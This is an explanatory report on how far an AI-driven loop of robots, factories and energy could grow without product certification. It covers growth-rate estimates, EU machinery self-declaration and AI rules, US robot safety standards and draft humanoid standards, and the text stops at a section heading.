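# Which parts of a robot, factory and energy growth loop can expand without product certification

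## The growth loop and the ways its hardware gets approved

An industrial growth loop is a set of robots, factories, chips and power plants whose output is used to build more of them. Industry has always worked partly this way, since steel mills are built with steel and machine tools make parts for other machine tools. Labour keeps the loop slow, because new factories need workers and factories cannot produce them. If artificial intelligence (AI) could do people's work, including manual work through robots, this limit would disappear. Several researchers calculate that physical output could then double every year or two.

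Their calculations concern what industry could physically produce, but hardware also has to be lawful to sell and use. A new airliner or reactor design waits years for a regulator's approval, and a loop that depended on a steady supply of such designs could grow only as fast as regulators approved them. Much industrial hardware is easier to bring to market. Product certification means a decision, required before a product can be sold or used, by a body other than the maker that the product's design meets set requirements. Hardware "escapes certification" if its new designs can lawfully be sold and used without any outside body first approving them, though other duties may still apply. The growth literature has mostly not examined how much of the loop escapes certification.

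### The industrial explosion in three stages

The best-known description of the loop is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They present it as rough and say they have limited confidence in its conclusions. They divide the process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Factory workers wear cameras and microphones, and software monitors their work and gives each of them instructions. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual performance could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a gain of roughly tenfold. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

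Fully autonomous robot factories come next. The factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they can reproduce, though no single robot copies itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year with present physical technology, though they write "a few years" in one passage of their appendix. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

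The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. The estimates for this stage are based on biology (fruit fly populations can double in days, rats in about six weeks), so they are speculative. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill rename the two later stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing".

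Product certification mainly affects the middle stage. AI-directed labour can begin with equipment that factories already own, and nobody can yet build the machines for the nanotechnology stage, so there are none to certify.

### How to compute the fastest possible growth

Davidson and Hadshar get their one-year figure partly from a ratio. Each year, American manufacturing produces value equal to a little under half that of its physical capital. If all of that value were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the estimate, mostly because AI could run the same plants better. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does the same kind of calculation for every sector of the economy at once. Damon Binder is a physicist by training and a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder that was formerly Open Philanthropy.

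Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), his shorter essay for general readers, gives aluminium as an example. One entry shows the electricity, ore and machining used to smelt it, and another shows how much of it goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. The latest detailed tables cover 2017.

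The calculation itself fits on one line. Let *x* be the list of yearly outputs of all 398 sectors. Those sectors use up inputs *Ax*, they need *Dx* to replace equipment as it wears out, and they must hold a stock of capital goods *Bx*. If nobody consumes anything and every sector grows at the same rate *g*, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

In the equation, output equals inputs used up, plus replacements, plus additions to the capital stock. For a given set of production methods, only one mix of sectors satisfies this equation with positive output in every sector. That mix's *g* is the maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by *g*. In a one-sector economy, a $100 million factory that produced $50 million of new factory a year, after inputs and wear, would have a *g* of 0.5 and would double in about 1.4 years.

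The answer is so high because the equation leaves out labour. In today's economy, an extra factory without staff produces nothing, so people consume about four-fifths of output, as Binder points out, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' growth models, reaches the same point from theory. While machines and workers complement each other, the scarcer one limits output, and machines alone cannot sustain growth. Once machines can fully replace workers, growth depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year, and it continues even if technology stops improving.

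Binder includes the cost of automation in his model. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it runs almost around the clock. Replacing each worker also takes computing power. In his model, a server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. That number of workers depends on an estimate of the human brain's processing rate, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

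If labour were free and plants ran day and night except for realistic maintenance stops, growth could reach 0.85 a year. Charging for robots and computing at these central costs lowers the rate to 0.79, a doubling in about 0.88 years. More expensive mining and a move away from fossil fuels lower it to 0.70. Delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures lower it further to 0.59, a doubling in about 1.2 years. These figures assume that people consume nothing beyond what production requires. If they instead consume the share of output that a standard model of saving suggests, the rate falls to 0.32 and the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years. Energy matters more than metals here. An all-electric economy running on solar panels and batteries, or on nuclear plants, grows noticeably more slowly than a fossil-fuelled one.

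The order of magnitude seems fairly robust to the inputs. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive still gives a doubling time of 1.5 years, before accounting for resource costs and delays. Binder also ran a coarser version for other rich countries, assuming free labour and present-day plant use. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he distrusts, the results range from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France. The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence than it might be, because they thank Binder for suggesting the approach. Binder says he wrote the appendices, which contain the mathematics and the country comparison, with heavy AI assistance and polished them less than the main text.

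The result describes physical output under full automation, which does not exist, and Binder does not convert it into gross domestic product. It also describes an economy already reorganized for growth. He expects electricity generation, starting from today's economy, to double in about four years and again in another two.

### What the fastest-growing economy produces

An economy growing at its maximum rate makes different things from the present one. *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists the sectors that dominate it:

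| Sector | Share at maximum growth | Multiple of present share | Share of US output now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 19.5% | 4.1 times | 4.7% |
| Machinery | 17.1% | 16 times | 1.1% |
| Primary metals | 6.7% | 11 times | 0.6% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4% | 6.4 times | 1.0% |
| Electronics | 6.4% | 5.8 times | 1.1% |
| Motor vehicles | 6.2% | 3.4 times | 1.8% |
| Robot manufacturing | 1.4% | n/a | n/a |
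| Data centres | 0.5% | n/a | n/a |

Together the eight make up about 64% of output. The six that already exist at any real scale make up about 10% today. Binder warns against taking the shares literally because they use current prices, which would change a great deal as the economy rebalanced. He considers the multiples more informative.

Even with that warning, the list makes it somewhat plausible at first that the loop is lightly regulated. It includes no aircraft or reactors, and the makers of machinery, the item that expands most, usually declare their own products compliant. Construction, the largest item, is regulated mainly by planning and building offices.

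Adding up the shares of uncertified sectors does not show how much of the loop can grow freely. The inputs in an input-output table work like ingredients in a recipe, and a small one can hold up everything if nothing can replace it. A machine shop without a circuit breaker has no power and cannot run, even if the breaker is worth only a thousandth of the shop's output. Electricity supply, which every sector needs, is not among the eight sectors. A sector's size shows how much hardware somebody has to build, but input-output tables don't record the facts that determine whether approval could hold the sector up.

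### Forms of approval

Laws differ by country and product, but most arrangements fall on the following scale, from strictest to loosest.

| Form | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate or licence | A government regulator approves the design before use | A new airliner |
| Pre-market review | An agency examines a new substance or product before manufacture or sale | A new industrial chemical in the United States |
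| Third-party assessment or listing | An independent body or private laboratory checks the product against requirements | A solar inverter for an American rooftop |
| Self-declaration or self-certification | The maker decides and keeps the evidence; authorities may check later | A conventional industrial robot arm in the European Union |
| Voluntary standard | Maker and buyer agree to follow it | A chip-making tool |
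| No product rule | Nobody | A casting mould |

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft or engine design. Getting one takes years, but afterwards the manufacturer can build copies under a production approval without having the design approved again. Reactors need licences from a nuclear regulator, which reviews the plant as well as the design.

Listing is a private laboratory's confirmation that a product meets a safety standard, backed by repeated inspections of the factory. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, recognises such laboratories as Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories (NRTLs). Their nearest European counterparts are notified bodies, independent organisations that EU states designate to assess products that makers may not assess themselves. For all other CE-marked products, the maker assesses its own product, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration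 of conformity and applies the mark, a process called self-declaration. American vehicle law has a similar system called self-certification, in which a truck maker certifies that its vehicle meets federal standards and the regulator checks afterwards.

Hardware needs certification where the law requires a certificate, a licence, a review or a listing, but not where it falls under self-declaration, self-certification, a voluntary standard or no product rule. This boundary is a legal one. In practice, insurers, lenders and large buyers may refuse a product that lacks a laboratory's approval even when no statute requires it, which is best described as de facto certification.

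How much an approval slows growth depends on whether the approver can expand, as well as on how strict it is. A private laboratory charges fees, so it can use the income from more applications to hire engineers and buy test benches. A government agency's staffing depends on funding from a legislature, so a surge of applications may only lengthen the queue. For a loop that doubles every year or two, an approver's ability to expand could matter more than how many months one application takes today.

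A site permit allows someone to build or run an installation at a given place, whatever products go into it. Even a factory made up entirely of self-declared machines could stand idle without a building permit. Once the work is finished, a local code official (a fire, building or electrical inspector) may have to decide whether it meets the code in force there. Workplace law separately places duties on employers towards the people in a plant.

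A design needs approval only once, however many copies are built, but every new site needs its own permit. A loop that doubles its number of factories therefore roughly doubles its permit applications, unless the sites get larger. Eli Dourado, an economist who doubts that AI alone will end stagnation, thinks the obstacles lie mostly in site permitting. The passages quoted in *heretical thoughts on ai by eli dourado* blame land-use regulation and the obstacles to energy and transport projects, along with the cost of clinical trials. If he is right, a loop could avoid almost all product certification and still grow only as fast as planning offices approve its sites.

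### The thesis and its premises

The claim to test is that rapid expansion could run mainly through lightly regulated hardware, with newly certified aircraft and newly licensed reactors as useful extras that the loop can do without. It needs three premises:

- The loop's main hardware escapes certification.
- Where some piece of hardware does not escape, either a substitute that does escape can do its job, or the approver can work quickly enough and grow with demand.
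- For whatever is left, designs that already hold a certificate or licence suffice, because makers can keep building copies.

Binder's method lends some support to the last of these. He assumes the production methods of 2017 and no new technology except what replaces labour. Every aircraft, turbine and reactor in his tables is therefore of an already approved type, and the growth rates do not depend on certifying any new design for them. However, the robots are new, as are many of the machines that would replace a driver or a crane operator.

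The assumption that technology stays frozen is also the one least likely to last. Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock of robots to double between one and five times before better designs double its growth rate. Products would then change every few years or faster. A two-year approval is much harder to tolerate for a machine whose successor arrives before the approval is finished than for a turbine that stays in production for twenty years. The thesis therefore looks strongest for the early part of an industrial explosion, when growth comes mostly from copying existing designs.

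A single indispensable link could stop the growth loop if that link had no substitute, no usable existing design and an approver that could not expand. Otherwise, approval only delays the loop, and Binder has calculated how much such delays matter in a fast-growing economy.

### What delay costs

He defines a lag as the time between the production of a capital good and the moment it enters service. Meanwhile the good contributes nothing, and in an economy growing at rate *g* a wait of *t* years multiplies its effective cost by *e*<sup>*gt*</sup>. Slower growth makes waiting cheaper, so he repeats the calculation until the growth rate and the cost of waiting agree. The results, for round-the-clock plants with central robot and computing costs, are these growth rates per year:

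| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

With no lag on structures, a half-year lag on equipment cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.64 and lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to thirteen. After five years, the economy is about 24 times its starting size instead of 52 times. Even the worst combination in the table, a lag of half a year for equipment and two years for structures, gives a doubling time of about a year and a half, before accounting for resource costs and consumption.

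The lags in this table fall on every unit, which is not true of all approval delays. A fire inspection that keeps each finished battery installation switched off for three months is a lag of this kind, and a damaging one, because all the capital is already in place and idle. A construction delay of the same length does less harm because materials arrive over the length of the build, so Binder counts the effective lag as roughly half the construction time. He notes that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. A permit required before anyone orders steel ties up very little hardware, although it still postpones the plant. Approval of a new design delays only that design, and the factory can keep making the old one in the meantime. The table therefore probably overstates the damage from design approval, except where no older design will do.

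### Whether regulation could stop it

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), and different views on regulation explain only part of that gap.

Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment, but he does not think it can stop deployment everywhere, because an automated economy could grow up almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable. In his view, if one American state forbids the robots, the factories will go to a neighbouring state. If the United States forbids them and China does not, China will end up with a vastly larger industrial base. Even a ban by both countries would have to bind every other country indefinitely. Forethought, summarising an interview with him, goes further and says roughly annual doubling would hold even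 under "heavy regulation". His published calculation does not show that, because it has no term for regulation. The closest thing to one is the lag table.

The argument from competition is persuasive against a global ban but weaker against slower forms of restraint, because a permissive country still needs either its own whole chain of suppliers or imports from countries with stricter rules.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give regulation more weight. *Explosive growth from AI automation* reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could push world output growth above 30% a year, starting with regulation, which the economist Ben Jones and others have raised. The abstract also lists the intensity of regulatory responses first among its uncertainties. Yet Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is "unlikely" (a probability of 10 to 33%) to block explosive growth, for reasons similar to Binder's. Controls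 would need lasting international coordination against very strong incentives. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers between the 1780s and the 1840s, but smugglers got both out of the country until the government gave up.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation of AI itself: limits on large training runs, copyright rules that restrict training data, and bans on unsupervised AI in courtrooms and hospitals. They do not discuss whether a grid battery or a gas turbine needs approval, so their probability should not be applied to that question. Their model can still be used to think about partial restrictions. In it, even if a quarter of all tasks stayed closed to automation, for legal or other reasons, and were very hard to substitute for, output could rise about eightfold before the remaining human work held it back.

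Many economists who doubt explosive growth rely on a different argument. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to "weak links", the production bottlenecks that growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat as serious constraints. Hardware waiting for an approver with no spare capacity would also be a weak link, though its cause would be legal rather than technical.

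Regulation might matter even if it only slowed growth, because Binder's estimate is only slightly above the 30% annual growth threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu use. Binder's rate after consumption is 0.32 a year, or about 38% annual growth, while the threshold corresponds to a rate of about 0.26. The two measures differ, since Binder's tracks physical output and the threshold applies to gross world product. With plants running only as hard as they do today, Binder's rate is 0.23, already below the threshold.

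## Robot arms and machine tools: the maker declares its own product safe

Machinery expands most in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so a growth loop would need huge numbers of robot arms and machine tools, in many new designs. In the European Union, most of these machines qualify for self-declaration, so their makers can sell a new design without anyone else's approval.

Directive 2006/42/EC governs this procedure today. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace it on 20 January 2027. (The Regulation as first printed gives 14 January, but *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, gives the corrected date.) The Regulation keeps the procedure for most machines but ends self-declaration for a short list of products. It also adds requirements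 for software, cybersecurity and machines that learn. Unlike the Directive, it applies in every member state without needing national laws.

### One robot arm from design to sale

Suppose a company has designed an arm with a gripper that loads metal blanks into a lathe. Its engineers start with a risk assessment. They describe how people will use the machine and how they might predictably misuse it, for instance by reaching in to free a jammed part. They list the hazards, estimate each risk from the severity and probability of the possible injury, and decide which risks they must reduce. Under the Regulation, the engineers must first design the hazard out if they can, then add guards or other protective devices, and only then warn users about any remaining risk.

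The assessment shows which of the Regulation's "essential health and safety requirements" apply to the arm. These are binding, but they mostly set goals and leave the technical solution to the engineers. For example, the arm must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and a fault in its control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. Companies usually show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must presume that a product built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The company may choose another solution if it has evidence that the solution works.

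That evidence goes into a technical file, which contains the drawings, the risk assessment, the standards applied, calculations and test results, the instructions for users, and the measures that keep later units the same as the first. If the arm's safety depends on sensor data, the file also describes how the company developed and tested the system and what its limits are. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the arm goes on sale. The company must keep it for at least ten years and hand it over if an authority gives a good reason for asking. Authorities can also demand the source code of safety software if they cannot check compliance without it.

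Finally, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the arm's compliance. It then applies the CE mark and can sell the arm throughout the EU.

The company does not apply to an outside body for approval, so there is no queue. How long the assessment takes depends on the company's own engineers and test benches, and approval capacity grows with the industry. If AI could do engineers' work, it could also draft risk assessments and technical files, although physical tests would still take time. Later copies of the arm need no new assessment unless the design changes.

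A company that builds an arm for use in its own factory counts as a manufacturer and must go through the same steps before switching it on. A growth loop that never sold a robot would therefore still have to produce the files and declarations.

### Arms sold without a task

Manufacturers usually sell industrial arms without a gripper, a tool or a program. Such an arm cannot perform any specific application, and its only purpose is to become part of another machine. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation it is therefore usually "partly completed machinery". Its maker still assesses the risks and compiles a technical file, but leaves out requirements that only the finished machine can meet. The maker signs a declaration of incorporation instead of a declaration of conformity, supplies assembly instructions and does not apply the CE mark for machinery.

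The company that adds the gripper, fencing, conveyor and program to a robot arm creates the finished machine, called a robot cell, and is legally its manufacturer. This is often a specialist firm called an integrator, and sometimes the factory that will use the cell. The company has to assess the whole cell, including risks that arise only because several machines work together. The law gives it the main duty because an arm's dangers depend on its job. An arm may be fairly harmless when it stacks empty boxes but lethal when it swings a cutting tool.

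An arm maker assesses each design once, but every different robot cell needs its own assessment and declaration. In a loop that doubled every year or two, integrators would probably produce most of the safety paperwork for robot arms, but none of it would have to wait for an outside decision.

General-purpose robots fit these definitions badly. A machine that lacks only the software for an application its maker foresees counts as complete. But the preamble to the Regulation describes a specific application as the "well-defined operations" for which a product is designed. An arm with a hand and a learned model that attempts any task a user describes has no defined set of operations. If its maker sells it as a complete machine, the risk assessment has to cover everything buyers can reasonably be expected to ask of it. Selling it as partly completed machinery leaves most of that assessment to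 the customer.

### Machine tools and the listed exceptions

A computer-controlled lathe or milling machine normally leaves its factory ready to work, so its maker completes every step from risk assessment to CE mark. The maker does not need a notified body either, because lathes and milling machines are not on the list in Annex I of the Regulation of machines that may need one.

| Type of machine | Who assesses it |
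|---|---|
| Not in Annex I: most robot cells, lathes and milling machines | The maker |
| Annex I, Part B | The maker, if harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications cover all the relevant requirements and the maker follows them; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I, Part A | Always a notified body |

Part B has 19 entries, including several kinds of woodworking saw, chainsaws, metal presses, plastics-moulding machines and equipment that lifts people more than three metres. It also covers light curtains and other devices that detect people, and the logic units that run safety functions.

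Part B covers metal presses and moulding machines only if a person loads or unloads them, because the danger is to that person's hands. If a robot both loads and unloads a press, the press falls outside Part B, and its maker may self-declare even where no harmonised standard exists. A fully automated factory would therefore face lighter product rules for these machines than a staffed one.

Part A contains six categories, which the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the law, describes as having a higher risk factor:

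- removable mechanical transmission devices, such as the detachable shafts that carry power from a tractor to another machine, including their guards
- guards for those devices
- lifts for servicing vehicles
- portable impact tools driven by explosive cartridges, such as some nail guns
- safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving"
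- machinery with embedded systems of that kind, if nobody has put those systems on the market separately, and in respect of those systems only

Under the Directive, makers of the four mechanical products could self-declare if they followed harmonised standards. The Regulation removes that option.

The maker of a Part A product can choose among three kinds of check by a notified body. The body can examine one example of the design and leave the maker to control production, approve the maker's whole quality system for design and production, or verify a single machine. The first two suit mass production because the body does not inspect every unit. Existing notified bodies can hire more staff as demand rises, but a member state must designate any new one, and other states can object.

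### What counts as a safety function that learns

Whether AI-driven robots stay on the self-declared route depends on the two machine-learning categories. These cover only systems that use machine learning, have at least partly self-evolving behaviour, and ensure a safety function, so a neural network alone does not put a robot in either category. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Stopping an arm when someone enters its cell is a safety function, but choosing how to grip a casting ordinarily is not.

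The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers a common design in which a company trains a neural network to recognise people, freezes its parameters and sells it as the sensor that stops the arm. The network came from machine learning and performs a safety function, but it cannot change after the sale.

Several passages suggest that such a frozen model falls outside Part A. The preamble excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving". Elsewhere, the Regulation treats evolution as something that happens during a machine's working life. Makers must assess hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour and prevent dangerous changes to its settings during a "learning phase".

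There is also an argument for including frozen networks. The exclusion in the preamble also requires that the software be programmed only to execute certain automated functions, which describes a trained network poorly. As reasons for outside assessment, the preamble cites that learning systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected. A frozen network also depends on its training data and is as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning.

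The wording seems to favour the narrower reading, since "self-evolving" most naturally describes something that still changes. That reading is risky to rely on, though, because a preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not bind them as its articles do. A company that declared its own frozen people-detector safe would face the consequences if an authority disagreed.

Retraining complicates the question, because a company might freeze each version of the software and send its robots a new one every month. The Regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that affects safety so much that the machine needs certain new protective measures. Planned updates therefore do not require a new assessment by themselves, provided that the original risk assessment covered them. This matters a good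 deal for the loop because robot software might improve much faster than robot bodies.

### Keeping the learned part away from safety

A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by letting a learned controller decide how the arm moves and putting a conventional safety controller around it. The safety controller runs fixed code that limits speed, force and reach, and it cuts power if a light curtain detects a person. If the learned controller makes a mistake, the safety controller stops the arm before it can hurt anyone. Because the learned controller performs no safety function, neither machine-learning category applies, and the company may self-declare the robot. If the safety controller's maker sells it as a separate component, it falls under Part B, but the maker may self-declare it too by following harmonised standards.

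This works best in an enclosed cell, where engineers can fix the boundaries in advance and stopping is always safe. It works less well where people and robots share a space and the robot has to recognise people to protect them. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, gives vision systems that detect humans and autonomous anti-collision devices as examples of AI that affects safety. A walking robot may also fall over when it loses power, and safety standards for such machines are still missing.

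Even when a robot needs a learned safety function, its maker may not need a notified body. If a notified body has already assessed a people-detecting camera as a separate safety component, building that camera into a robot does not by itself require a second assessment. One certified camera could then be used in many robot designs, and notified bodies would have far fewer products to examine.

The notified-body procedures apply to machinery and to separately sold safety components, but the rules for partly completed machinery don't require a notified body. On that wording, a company could sell a bare robot arm containing a learning safety system under a declaration of incorporation, and the integrator would have to involve the notified body once the cell was finished.

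A learning robot outside Part A must still comply with the rest of the Regulation. If its behaviour evolves and it can operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must keep it within a "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. The first requirement would be hard to meet for a robot that learns any job on request, whoever assesses it.

### The AI Act and the 2026 change

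The EU's AI Act of 2024 could have added another assessment. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires third-party assessment. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Makers of products under Section A, which included machinery, must comply with the Act and the product law in parallel, which Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, calls a dual-compliance model. For products under Section B, the Act's requirements apply to makers only through the product law.

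The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

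Industry argues that the change avoids duplicate assessments. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer might otherwise have had to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then assess the complete machine containing it under the Machinery Regulation. After the change, the manufacturer should need only one assessment.

The objection is that machinery has left one set of AI rules before the replacement exists. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports that the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. The Omnibus itself states that the 2028 deadline is meant to avoid "a legal gap".

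If the Commission meets that deadline, the gap will be smaller than it first appears. The same law postponed the Act's high-risk duties for other regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, so the rules for AI in machinery will not lag behind those for AI in lifts or medical devices. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning systems, including the notified-body requirement, start in January 2027. The larger danger is that the Commission is late or writes weak requirements, because the amendment would not return machinery to the AI Act in either case. EUROGIP also thinks the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. It noted in August 2026 that there were no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet, although manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime.

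Whether a robot falls under Part A now affects both whether it needs a third-party assessment and whether the coming AI requirements apply to it. Those requirements apply to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and for machinery that classification depends on whether the law demands a third-party assessment. A robot with a learned controller inside a conventional safety system would probably avoid both the notified body and most of the new requirements.

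### The United States: no approval and no declaration

No American agency approves an industrial robot before sale, and the manufacturer does not have to sign anything like the EU declaration. OSHA regulates employers and has no standard specifically for industrial robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on every employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Workers injured by a badly designed robot may sue its maker.

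The robot's electrical equipment is a partial exception. OSHA requires employers to use approved electrical equipment, and approval often means listing by a private laboratory that OSHA recognises. An American robot cell may therefore need a laboratory's approval for its electrical cabinet, even though nobody approves the robot's movements. For equipment built for a particular customer, the manufacturer's own test data can be enough.

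The main technical guidance is ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025. Part 1 is for robot makers and covers matters such as stopping functions, limits on movement and the reliability of safety controls. Part 2 is for integrators and covers the finished cell, including its layout, its guards and the ways people may work near the arm. The revision makes the requirements for safety controls more detailed, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, and covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could cause injury. The Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, publishes the American version, R15.06.

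Neither document is law, and neither requires an outside body to certify the robot. Buyers often write R15.06 into their contracts, and OSHA can use it as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. In the EU, a version of ISO 10218 gives its users the presumption of conformity only if the Official Journal cites it, and following it is still voluntary.

### How far to trust self-declaration

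The Machinery Regulation allows self-declaration on the grounds that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and so is best placed to assess them. But the manufacturer also has a commercial reason to find its own product safe. The main safeguard is market surveillance, in which national authorities check products already on sale and can order a maker to correct, withdraw or recall them. Importers must check that a foreign maker has done its assessment and, where the risks warrant it, test samples of the machines they have put on sale. Distributors must check for the CE mark and the declaration. Neither has to test a machine before selling it, so a dangerous machine that its maker has declared safe can stay on sale until someone discovers the problem.

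The Regulation's preamble refers to a large number of accidents caused by machinery, but that does not show how many of the machines had false or careless declarations, since good machines also injure people when they are poorly installed or maintained. The preamble also reports that experience with the old Directive revealed "inadequacies and inconsistencies" in product coverage and assessment procedures. Lawmakers still kept self-declaration for the great majority of machines. This suggests they did not think it had failed, though they also wanted to spare small companies, which make up about 98% of the sector.

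Better evidence may come from a reporting duty in the Regulation. Member states had to send the Commission data by July 2025 on accidents, near misses and defects found through market surveillance, for the listed machines and any others that concerned them. The Commission's first report on the data was due a year later. Such data can reveal a dangerous type of machine, but they are not a good measure of the overall rate of non-compliance, because inspectors tend to check where they expect problems. Measuring that rate would require random samples of declared machines.

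The Commission can use what it learns to change Annex I without a new law. It may move a type of machine into Part A if the machine poses a serious risk and at least one of three things is true: makers keep misapplying the standards despite market surveillance, standards are lacking, or it is uncertain how to assess the risks of a new technology. Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two. If AI-driven arms caused a run of serious accidents, their makers could therefore lose the right to self-declare, at a time when a growth loop was producing far more of these arms than are made today.

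## Humanoid and mobile robots: machines that arrive before their safety standards

Cutting power to a robot arm usually makes it safe, because its brakes lock and bolts hold it to the floor. A two-legged robot, however, stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. If an emergency stop cuts its power, it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. Nearly all models have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. If one fell over without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still trap someone underneath. *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs.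 the International Landscape* (Robot Today, 2026), a trade overview, adds that the robot may drop its load and that the impact may set its lithium battery on fire.

A partial remedy is a controlled stop, in which the robot takes a last step and crouches before switching off its motors. This requires working legs, battery and balance software, any of which may have failed. Fixed safety code that cuts the power is the usual safeguard for an AI-driven arm, but it does not work for a walking robot, because the balance software has to keep running through the emergency. In many recent humanoids, that software is a trained neural network.

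### Where the existing standards end

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. The published draft covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This can also include four-legged robots and two-wheeled balancing robots. The standard does not use the word "humanoid" because the industry cannot agree on how many arms, legs or wheels a humanoid has.

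BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the proposal for the standard as the British standards body published it, explains why the older standards are not enough:

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the cells around them | Risks that arise because a robot moves around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Actively balanced machines, which it excludes |
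| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Actively balanced robots in workplaces closed to the public | Integration into a particular job, left to a later Part 2 |

ISO approved the project in May 2025. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, quoted in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), says more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish around May 2028. She calls this 36-month schedule fast for a standard. Robot Today expected publication in 2026 or 2027, which now looks too early. In June 2026 the text was still a committee draft, open for comments within ISO's robotics committee. After the committee agrees, at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve a draft standard, and a final draft must then pass a second vote with the same threshold, according to ISO's monthly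 bulletin (2026).

The finished standard will still have gaps that matter to a growth loop. The draft does not cover hazards from underground work, explosive atmospheres or handling molten metal, so it would give little help to a company that wanted to use walking robots in mines and foundries. Those industries are important here because primary metals take up eleven times their present share of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls throughout.

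Wheels avoid most of the problem, because a pair of arms on a broad, heavy wheeled base does not fall over when its power goes off. Some humanoids already have wheeled bases, and ISO has a separate working draft for industrial mobile robots that do not balance actively. A growth loop would build most of its own factories, so it could give them flat floors and use legged robots only where nothing else can reach.

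### How far a person must stay from a moving robot

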